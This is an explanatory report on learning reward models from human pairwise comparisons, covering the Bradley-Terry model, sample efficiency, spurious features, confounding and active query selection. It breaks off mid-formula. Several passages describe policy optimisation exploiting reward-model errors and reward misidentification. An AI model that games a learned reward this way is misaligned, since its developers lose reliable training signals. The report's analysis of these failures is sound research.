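# Sample efficiency and confounding in learning reward functions from human preferences

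## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function turns what it did into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's policy (the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses actions) to increase that number. An Atari game comes with a reward function, its score, but nobody can write one down for most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot. It is hard to write a formula over camera pixels and joint angles that is high when a table is clean and low otherwise, and harder still to write one for whether an answer is tactful.

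One way to get a reward function is to learn it from people's choices. A rater looks at two options, such as two clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A program fits a function, called the reward model, to many such comparisons, and a second program trains the policy to score well on that function. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a standard way to train language models. But each choice carries very little information, so raters have to make a great many of them. The reward model can also learn to reward a feature that often accompanied the options people liked but wasn't the reason they liked them.

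### Why ask for comparisons

Demonstrations are an alternative to comparisons, but raters often can't demonstrate the behaviour they want. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) note that people find robot arms with many joints too difficult to steer. They also cite research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. With language models, the main obstacle is the time and skill it takes to write an ideal answer, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as a reason why developers use comparisons in addition to written examples.

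In theory, a score from 1 to 5 can carry more than twice as much information as a choice between two options, but raters use the scale differently. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) describes some food tasters who spread their scores over the whole range and others who kept to one part of it. It also quotes two food researchers who called the scoring scale a "rubber yardstick" because the gap between two samples shrank when a third, better sample was served with them.

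*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) measured the difference on seven tasks, such as judging the areas of circles or the relevance of search results, with 100 crowd workers for each task. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to compare items or give numbers, then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which was larger. The workers who compared items finished sooner in all seven tasks and had a lower error rate in six. In the circle task, they had an error rate of 6% and took 98 seconds, compared with 17% and 181 seconds for the workers who gave numbers. The exception on error rate was the rating of advertising tag-lines. That task had no true answer, and "error" meant disagreement among workers (44% for comparing, 42% for giving numbers).

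Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both compare and rate 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings reached 0.795 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement when built from comparisons, and 0.697 when built from ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The comparisons gave an order but no absolute scale, so the researchers still needed some ratings to tell a good painting from the best of a poor set.

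### The three steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure as three processes that feed one another:

1. The current policy produces behaviour, a program picks pairs of short clips from it, and a rater says which clip in each pair is better.
2. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its scores match the rater's choices as closely as possible.
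3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn as high a score as it can. The new behaviour supplies new pairs for the first step.

For a language model, the options being compared are answers to the same prompt. Developers start with a model already trained on ordinary text and example answers. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. When developers train the policy on the reward, they normally subtract from it a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, combine reward learning and policy training by adjusting the policy directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation keeps the same assumption about how rewards give rise to choices.

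### The Bradley-Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward of option A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. A lead of 3 gives 0.95. No lead, however large, gives exactly 1, so the model always leaves room for a rater to pick the worse option.

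If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and raters should pick A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Adding 5 to both rewards gives 7 and 6 but changes neither the difference nor the probability, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the first pair of rewards from the second. Only differences in reward can be learned, and a reward of 7 does not by itself mean that an option is good. In practice, researchers fix the zero point by convention. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, set the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero. With language models, raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction.

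To fit the reward model, the program looks for the function r that makes the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

loss = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

with the sum running over all comparisons. In the example, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Each answer also pushes on the gap between the two rewards, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer. A choice of A widens the gap with force 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it with force 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. If all 100 pick A, nothing pushes back, and the fitted gap grows until some other constraint stops it. The size of a difference in reward therefore comes entirely from raters' inconsistency.

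In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed using comparisons to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A person judging the same two specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one, so Thurstone used the proportion of choices to set the distance between them on a scale with an arbitrary origin. He converted proportions to distances with the normal distribution. Several people independently proposed a logistic version, and *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) credits Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess with what seems to be the first. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed theirs in 1952 for taste tests, and it gives results very similar to Thurstone's. In one of their examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in one tasting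 out of ten and the second judge chose it in seven out of ten, but the diets hardly differed in the pooled data. Roboticists later used comparisons to learn rewards, mostly as weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced those sums with deep neural networks in experiments on Atari games and simulated robots.

The pork judges illustrate a limit of the model. It assumes one reward behind everyone's choices, but real choices may not fit any single reward. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that when the assumption fails, fitting finds the closest approximation the model allows,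 weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

### What one answer is worth

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit, so identifying a ranking requires a minimum number of comparisons. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives this minimum as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings. Ten essays, for example, can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying one ranking takes 21.8 bits and therefore at least 22 comparisons, even if the rater never errs and every question halves the remaining possibilities.

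Most answers to a comparison provide less than one bit of information. Some provide little because they are predictable. If the reward model already gives A a 95% chance, the answer can add at most 0.29 bits. For this reason, Bıyık and colleagues expect each answer to provide less information as learning goes on. Other answers provide less because people are inconsistent. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses and judged them again three days later. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements, which made the data more reliable but left less of it.

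If each answer departs from a settled preference with the same probability, independently of earlier answers, 68% agreement between repeated answers implies an error rate of 20%. An answer with that error rate carries at most 0.28 bits about the preference behind it. Ordering the ten essays would then take nearly 80 comparisons, where a perfect rater needed 22. The sample is small and the assumption is crude, but the estimated loss is probably about the right size.

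The simplest reward model for language is a weighted sum of the features that a language model computes from an answer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model. Each feature needs a weight, but each comparison provides at most one bit of information. Researchers are therefore interested in sample efficiency, meaning how good a reward model or policy becomes for a given number of comparisons, and in active selection, which means asking people to compare the pairs that should be most informative.

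### Where optimisation leads

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate on options like those that raters saw. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting recovers the true preferences if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but their guarantee covers only pairs that could have appeared in the data. The third step then searches for behaviour that scores higher, which may have been rare or absent in the comparisons. This difference between the cases used to fit a model and the cases that arise in use is called distribution shift, and here the training procedure itself causes it.

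The search also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Imagine 1,000 equally good answers, scored by a reward model whose errors are random and average zero. The top-scoring answer will be one that the model overrates, typically by more than three times the usual size of an error. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that policy optimisation can concentrate on regions where the reward model's scores are too high, even if the model is accurate on average.

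Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons gives little warning of bad behaviour, because they come from the same source as the training comparisons. A reward model can pass this test and still produce bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls this failure reward misidentification. Collecting new comparisons during training helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps, though it limits improvements that the raters would have liked.

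### Too few comparisons, a spurious feature, a confounder

Suppose a baker who wants to know what customers like gives them two slices of bread, asks which is better, and fits a reward function to the answers. Three different faults can make the learned reward wrong, and each needs a different repair, but people tend to blame a single cause, usually a shortage of data.

Suppose customers care about flavour, which comes from slow fermentation. After twenty comparisons of loaves that also differ in salt, flour and baking time, several explanations fit the choices about equally well. The only problem is that the baker has too few comparisons, and a few hundred more of the same kind would show which explanation is right.

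If the slow-fermented loaves have all been baked in the old oven, which darkens the crust, customers will always prefer the darker slice even though they don't care about the crust. Crust colour is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the preferred options in the data but doesn't cause the preference. Two thousand more answers would fit "darker is better" and "slower is better" equally well, and a baker who optimises for darkness will end up selling burnt bread. The baker can fix this by adding a pale, slow-fermented loaf to the comparisons. If a few such loaves were already included, more data of the same kind would help, but slowly, because only the comparisons involving those loaves can separate the two explanations.

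Finally, suppose the customers choose what to taste. Those with a sweet tooth ask for two buns and pick the sweeter, while those who like sour bread ask for two slices of rye and pick the sourer. The baker pools the answers and concludes that people want sour rye, but the data only show that people who order rye want it sour. A customer with a sweet tooth who later receives rye will get the wrong loaf. The customers are the raters here, and their taste is a confounder in the strict sense because it influences both which comparisons they see and how they judge them. This error doesn't require a spurious feature, since sweetness and sourness really do cause the choices.

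Collecting more answers in the same way does not remove this error. The baker could assign the pairs at random, so that customers' tastes no longer affect which breads they try. Or the baker could record each customer's taste and adjust for it, but that works only if some sweet-toothed customers try the rye. Differences in taste confound the comparisons only if they also affect what people try. Bradley and Terry's two pork judges had opposite tastes, but each compared pork from every pair of diets five times, so their tastes did not affect what they ate.

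Researchers often use "confounding" more loosely than this report does. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) calls the length of a chatbot's answer a "confounding factor" because it distorts the reward that the model learns. This report would class length as a possible spurious feature, because it is a property of the answers and does not affect which prompts a rater sees. Confounding in the strict sense arises when the person who judges two answers also wrote the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats the user's objective as the confounder in that case. Its experiments could control for the objective because the researchers had a record of it, which developers who gather comparisons from ordinary chatbot users generally lack.

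## How many comparisons a simple linear reward needs

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a robot arm's speed and its distance from the table, or the numbers that a language model computes from an answer. With the features written φ₁ to φ_d, the reward is

r(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … + w_dφ_d(A)

and learning it means estimating the d weights. Since only the difference in reward matters, a comparison of A with B depends only on the differences between their features. Write z = φ(A) − φ(B) for the difference in one feature. A neural network is far more complicated than this, but in the linear case it is possible to calculate how many comparisons the weights require and to see where the calculation breaks down.

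### What one comparison adds

Take a reward with a single feature and a single weight w. A rater picks A with probability p = σ(wz). During fitting, each answer's push on the weight is its push on the reward gap times z, so a choice of A pushes w up by (1 − p)z and a choice of B pushes it down by pz. If w already has its true value, the pushes cancel on average. Their average square is

p(1 − p)²z² + (1 − p)p²z² = p(1 − p)z²

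Statisticians call this the Fisher information in the comparison. It measures how strongly the data favour the true weight over a wrong one. Information from separate comparisons adds up, and with many comparisons the fitted weight's standard error (its typical distance from the true value) is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for d features, with z² replaced by a d-by-d matrix of products of feature differences.

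The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to pick either option, 0.20 when the rater picks one option 73% of the time, and 0.05 at 95%. For the same feature difference, a comparison at 95% therefore gives about a fifth as much information as a toss-up. Information also grows with the square of the feature difference, so a choice between two almost identical answers reveals almost nothing about the weight, even though it is a toss-up. For a reward with one feature, a comparison is most informative when the difference is large enough for the rater to pick the better option about 92% of the time.

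Suppose the feature differences have mean 0 and variance 1, and p stays near one half. Each comparison then adds about 1/4 to the Fisher information, so the standard error after n comparisons is about 2/√n. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons, and 0.05 takes about 1,600.

### Two features that go together

Add a second feature whose differences have the same variance, and let ρ be the correlation between the two differences. In the bakery, the features might be fermentation time and crust colour, and a ρ close to 1 would mean that the slower loaf is nearly always the darker one. The average information in a comparison is now the matrix

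¼ × [ 1, ρ ; ρ, 1 ]

Inverting this matrix and dividing by n gives the variance of each fitted weight, which is 4 / (n(1 − ρ²)). A standard error of 0.1 means a variance of 0.01, so

n = 400 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Comparisons in which the features favour opposite options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.9 | about 2,100 | about 105 |
| 0.99 | about 20,000 | about 100 |
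| 1 | no finite number | none |

The last column covers the simple case where every feature difference is +1 or −1. When both features favour the same option, the answer gives information only about the sum of the two weights. Separating the weights requires pairs where one feature favours A and the other favours B, and 100 to 200 such pairs are enough at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, only one comparison in 200 is such a pair, so collecting 100 of them by chance takes about 20,000 comparisons. A baker who deliberately makes pale, slow-fermented loaves, so that the features disagree in half the comparisons, again needs only 400 comparisons.

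At a correlation of exactly 1 there are no such pairs. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so weights of 0.5 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as weights of 0 and 0.5. A correlation below 1 increases the number of comparisons needed, but at 1 no number of comparisons can identify the individual weights. The data then lack overlap, a condition that matters again when raters write their own prompts.

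This is also why held-out comparisons are so poor at detecting a bad reward. With 400 comparisons and a correlation of 0.99, the sum of the weights has a standard error of 0.10, but each weight has a standard error of 0.71. New pairs of the same kind nearly always vary both features together, so the typical error in their predicted reward gap is only 0.14, the same as with uncorrelated features. The error in the individual weights shows up when a policy changes one feature without the other.

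### The rate for d features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this result. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward really is a weighted sum of d known features, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

where C is a fixed constant and γ is the value of p(1 − p) in the most lopsided comparison that the assumptions allow. The error shrinks as the square root of d/n. Ten times as many features need about ten times as many comparisons, and half the error needs four times as many.

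The error here is the root mean square error in the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs that raters compared. In the two-feature example it is √(4d/n), which gives the 0.14 above. If some combination of features never varies in the comparisons, it contributes nothing to this average, however wrong its fitted weight is. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy only for combinations that do vary in the data.

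For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, √(4d/n) falls to 0.1 only after about 1.6 million comparisons. Real problems are probably easier. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful answers usually vary in far fewer directions than d, and ranking answers correctly takes less precision than measuring the gaps between them. But Zhu and colleagues' bound for non-linear rewards includes a term that does not shrink as n grows.

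### A policy that stays bad

A small error over the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four options, a true weight of −1 on the first feature and a true weight of 0.1 on the second:

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C only once. C is better than B by 1, so the rater picks C with probability 0.73. In the other 27% of cases, the rater picks B, and the program fits a positive weight to feature 1 because almost nothing else in the data bears on it. The policy then chooses A or B, which are at least 1 worse than D. Increasing n only adds comparisons of A with B, which have the same value of feature 1, so the average loss stays at about 0.27 for large n. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound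 of 0.1 for every n above 1. The error in their theorem still goes to zero, because the wrong weight affects only one of the n comparisons.

Their remedy is a pessimistic policy, which maximises the fitted reward minus a penalty that is larger for options whose features the comparisons cover poorly. With C as the reference point, D differs only in feature 2, which n − 1 comparisons test, so D's penalty shrinks as n grows. A and B differ from C in feature 1, which only one comparison tests, so their penalties do not shrink. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss falls at least as fast as 1/√n. They also simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. The ordinary policy kept performing poorly as comparisons were added, while the pessimistic one improved, although both used the same fitted weights.

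Pessimism works only if the comparisons cover the features of the best option. It penalises an excellent answer unlike any in the data just as it penalises a terrible one. Collecting new comparisons, where possible, may be better. For example, 25 comparisons of B with C would reduce the chance of a wrong majority to below 1%. The exact penalty is also hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near behaviour the data cover.

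### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend the analysis beyond linear rewards using two quantities. One is the margin, the gap between the true rewards of the two options in a pair. An error in the fitted gap can reverse the order of the options only if it is at least as large as the margin, so an imprecise fit can still rank them correctly when the margin is wide.

Connectivity measures coverage. Two candidate reward functions can disagree by different amounts on the pairs in the data and on the cases where the reward model will be used. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first disagreement to the second for any two candidates. If it is near zero, two reward functions can make almost the same predictions on the data and still rank new options differently. In the two-feature example, if the features vary independently in new cases, connectivity is 1 − ρ. It falls from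 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9 to 0.99.

Their bound combines the two. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

where D is a constant and the complexity term falls as comparisons accumulate. In simulations with 16 items, the researchers spread the true rewards out evenly without changing their order. This made the order easier to learn, mainly when comparisons were few. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

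Pukdee and colleagues also fitted a linear reward to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, using another reward model's judgements as the right answers.

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
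| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but outperforms the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that coverage matters. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only four datasets and the best-performing one was tested on its own kind of data. HH-RLHF has a wider margin and better connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, yet its accuracy is no higher.

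### Whether to ask about near-ties

If wide margins make learning easier, it seems odd to ask raters about pairs with narrow ones. Yet Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend exactly that. Their aim is to predict the preferred option in every pair of a fixed pool. For each pair, the program keeps a confidence interval for the reward gap. Once the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the program knows which option is better, and it gains little by narrowing the interval further. In the simpler of their two methods, the program always asks about the pair with the largest value of

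half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

Suppose each of d pairs tests a different feature, and all the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. Finding the sign of a weight requires a standard error smaller than the weight, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/weight². A method that spreads its questions evenly gives every pair the 1/ε² comparisons that only the last pair needs, or d/ε² in total. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

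The two findings are compatible, and both follow from the same 1/margin² scaling. Pukdee and colleagues compare different learning problems, and the ones with wide margins are easier. Zhao and Jun take the margins of one problem as given and decide how to divide the comparisons among its pairs. Most have to go to the near-ties, because the other pairs need few. If the near-ties don't matter for the intended use, there is no reason to collect comparisons for them.

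Asking only about near-ties can also give very poor results. In one of Zhao and Jun's synthetic tests, 60 pairs had wide margins and 40 had narrow ones, and the 40 all tested much the same combination of features. A common selection rule based only on the size of the estimated gap kept choosing those 40. It left other combinations almost untested and did much worse than the other methods, including random selection. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate method, which also uses the interval's width, did best. On real comparisons from HH-RLHF, their simpler rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs.

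### When no reward fits the choices

All these calculations assume that the choices follow a single reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that some reward will fit exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two sources. The assumption may fail if, for example, someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

When the assumption fails, more data cannot remove all of the error. In one simulation, the researchers broke the assumption and increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the assumption held, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8.

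The fitted reward then also depends on which pairs the collector shows, even if the raters stay the same. In the earlier example of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, the three fitted rewards are equal only if each pair is equally common. If nine comparisons in ten are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fit gives A a 65% chance against B, close to the true 67%. But it gives B only a 42% chance against C, where the true figure is also 67%.

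### Ranking more than two options

A rater can rank several answers instead of choosing between two. The usual model for this, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of K answers, choosing each with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks the best of those left in the same way, and so on. With two answers, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

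To train InstructGPT, its 2022 language model, OpenAI split each ranking of K options into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this converges on the right weights, but that fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient when data are plentiful. In their simulations with rankings of four and nine options, fitting the whole ranking gave a smaller error, by a larger margin with nine.

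The pairs from one ranking overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. If the options have nearly equal rewards, a ranking of four yields six pairs but only as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but only as much as 12.3. Splitting the rankings into pairs recovers the equivalent of 3.6 and 10.8 comparisons, respectively. Ranking mainly saves reading, since a rater reads four answers instead of the nearly eight in 3.8 separate comparisons. But people can keep only a few options in mind at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for rankings of no more than seven options.

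### Picking the best of N

Many developers generate N answers, have a person or a program pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what reward such data produce. If the rejected answer is instead a new random one, the fitted reward keeps the true order, but its scale depends on N. Suppose A is better than 90% of the model's answers and B is better than 50%. The fitted gap between them is about (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.6 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. A large gap in fitted reward may therefore reflect how developers built the dataset rather than how strongly anyone prefers A.

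A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen answers all come from the top of the range and the data contain few comparisons between middling answers. In a synthetic test, a larger N was better when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, an N of 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 it beat an N of 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with an N of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with an N of 2, and a small N never did better than a larger one.

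Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce, but this depends on what counts as a label. They count finding the best of N answers as log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. Picking the best of 16 answers 2,048 times would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 required when N was 2. A reward model picked the best answers in the experiment. With human raters, a large N saves work only if they can spot the best answer quickly, as they perhaps can with images.

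### Fitting scores or differences

When each answer already has a numerical score, developers can fit either the scores themselves or the differences between scores for the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that neither is always better. Taking differences cancels anything that depends only on the prompt, such as a scorer's harshness on a difficult question. But it also discards information, and the loss is serious if answers to the same prompt rarely differ in the features that matter.

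In a synthetic test without any prompt effect, fitting the scores directly gave the better policy. As Lee and colleagues increased the prompt effect, fitting differences became better. They also tried both methods on answers to 1,000 real prompts, scored by three different reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, fitting differences led to better choices of answer for all three. At 512 answers per prompt, the shortfall from the best available answer was 10% to 24% smaller than with direct fitting. They fitted numerical differences by least squares, and we don't yet know whether the same trade-off arises with the Bradley-Terry model.

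## Choosing which robot trajectories to compare

The baker needed far fewer comparisons after deliberately making loaves whose features disagreed. In robotics, a program can search for informative pairs automatically. A simulator produces thousands of trajectories (records of what a robot did over a few seconds), and the program estimates how much it would learn from a rater's answer about each pair. Researchers have improved this estimate, but it always comes from the reward model, which may be wrong.

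### Disagreement among three reward models

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated-robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Raters watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer, so each task took them between 30 minutes and five hours. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. At the US minimum wage, the answers for one game cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

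To choose the pairs, they trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, which left out some answers and repeated others. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Each model predicted which clip the rater would prefer, and the rater saw the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong and the rater's answer should help to correct it, whereas an answer they agree on is probably predictable from earlier ones.

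The researchers replaced this rule with random choice and reran the tasks with simulated raters. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. They called their rule "a crude approximation" and suggested that future work estimate the value of the information in each answer. They did not explain the failures, but one reason may be that three models are a very small sample of all the rewards that might fit the data.

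### Volume removal

With a linear reward, a program can keep track of the plausible weights much more thoroughly. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, did this for a simulated self-driving car. Their program also constructed new trajectories to compare, instead of picking from existing ones. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the method, called volume removal, in these steps:

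1. Start with a probability distribution over the possible weights. The program limits their overall size, because doubling every weight would not change which option is better.
2. Draw a large sample of weights w from the distribution.
3. For each candidate pair, use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate P(A | w) and P(B | w), the chances that a rater with weights w would pick A or B.
4. Give the pair the score

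   min( mean of 1 − P(A | w), mean of 1 − P(B | w) )

   where the means run over the sampled weights.
5. Show the rater the pair with the highest score. Multiply the probability of each w by the chance it gave to the rater's actual answer, and return to step 2.

The "volume" is the total probability left after the multiplication in step 5, before the program rescales it to 1. Weights that predicted the answer badly lose most of their probability. The score is the amount of probability guaranteed to be removed, whichever option the rater picks. In the driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not select pairs or did not construct new trajectories.

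### Why identical trajectories score so well

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in this score, which is that it gives a pair of identical trajectories the highest possible value.

Suppose a robot has two hypotheses, that the rater wants it to move fast and that the rater wants it to move slowly, each with probability 0.5. One candidate pair consists of two identical trajectories, so the rater would pick either with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses. The other pair has a fast trajectory and a slow one, so the rater would certainly pick the fast one under the first hypothesis and the slow one under the second.

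If the rater picks the fast trajectory in the second pair, "fast" keeps its probability of 0.5 and "slow" drops to 0. This removes half the volume and reveals what the rater wants. With the identical pair, either answer reduces both hypotheses from 0.5 to 0.25, which also removes half the volume but leaves them equally likely. Volume removal scores both pairs 0.5 because it counts how much probability disappears, regardless of which hypothesis loses it.

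Bıyık and colleagues replaced the score with information gain, which is

H(mean of P(A | w)) − mean of H(P(A | w))

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an answer, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew the rater's reward, so it is the part that comes from the rater's own inconsistency. For the identical trajectories, the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the fast and slow trajectories, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

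| Chance of picking A if "fast" is true | Chance of picking A if "slow" is true | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 73% | 27% | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |

Volume removal depends only on the average of the two predictions, which is 50% in each of the first four rows, so it scores those rows equally. Disagreement among reward models, measured as the variance of their predicted probabilities, does distinguish them. It rises from 0 for the identical pair to 0.25 for the pair with certain answers.

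Volume removal had worked in earlier experiments because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a local optimum, which was often more informative than the global optimum. But volume removal still produced pairs that people could hardly tell apart. For a robot that could move at 0 to 10 metres per second, a rater could have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four, and the simulated raters gave fewer wrong answers. In tests with people, 15 participants compared simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, and 12 compared movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task.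 In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from those questions.

The same calculation can determine when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract from each pair's information gain a penalty for asking about it, and the robot stops when the result is negative for every pair. To set the penalty, someone has to decide how many bits of information would justify the rater's time.

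### The time it takes to choose

An algorithm can take longer to choose a good pair of trajectories than a person takes to compare several bad pairs. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the Stanford ILIAD robotics laboratory's account of Bıyık and Sadigh's work, reports that generating one volume-removal query took an average of 79 to 189 seconds, depending on which of five simulated tasks was used. In that time, a person working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' raters could compare at least 15 randomly chosen pairs.

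Bıyık and Sadigh solved this by choosing ten pairs at once, which cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per pair. The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near-duplicates, so the answers after the first add little information. The best of their four methods therefore starts with a longer list of high-scoring pairs. It repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the one with the lower score, until ten are left. Working in batches requires more comparisons in total, because the program cannot use the first answer in a batch to choose the second pair.

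### PreferenceEKF

Estimating information gain requires a sample of the reward functions that are still plausible. Drawing one is fairly easy when the reward function has a handful of weights, but harder when it is a neural network with thousands. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone. Describing the uncertainty about those weights, including how their errors are correlated, would take a table of nearly 17 million numbers. Most researchers have therefore used ensembles or other rough substitutes.

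Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty in only 200 dimensions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. From these it extracts 200 directions in which the weights moved during training. After that, it only considers networks of the form

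θ = θ* + Az

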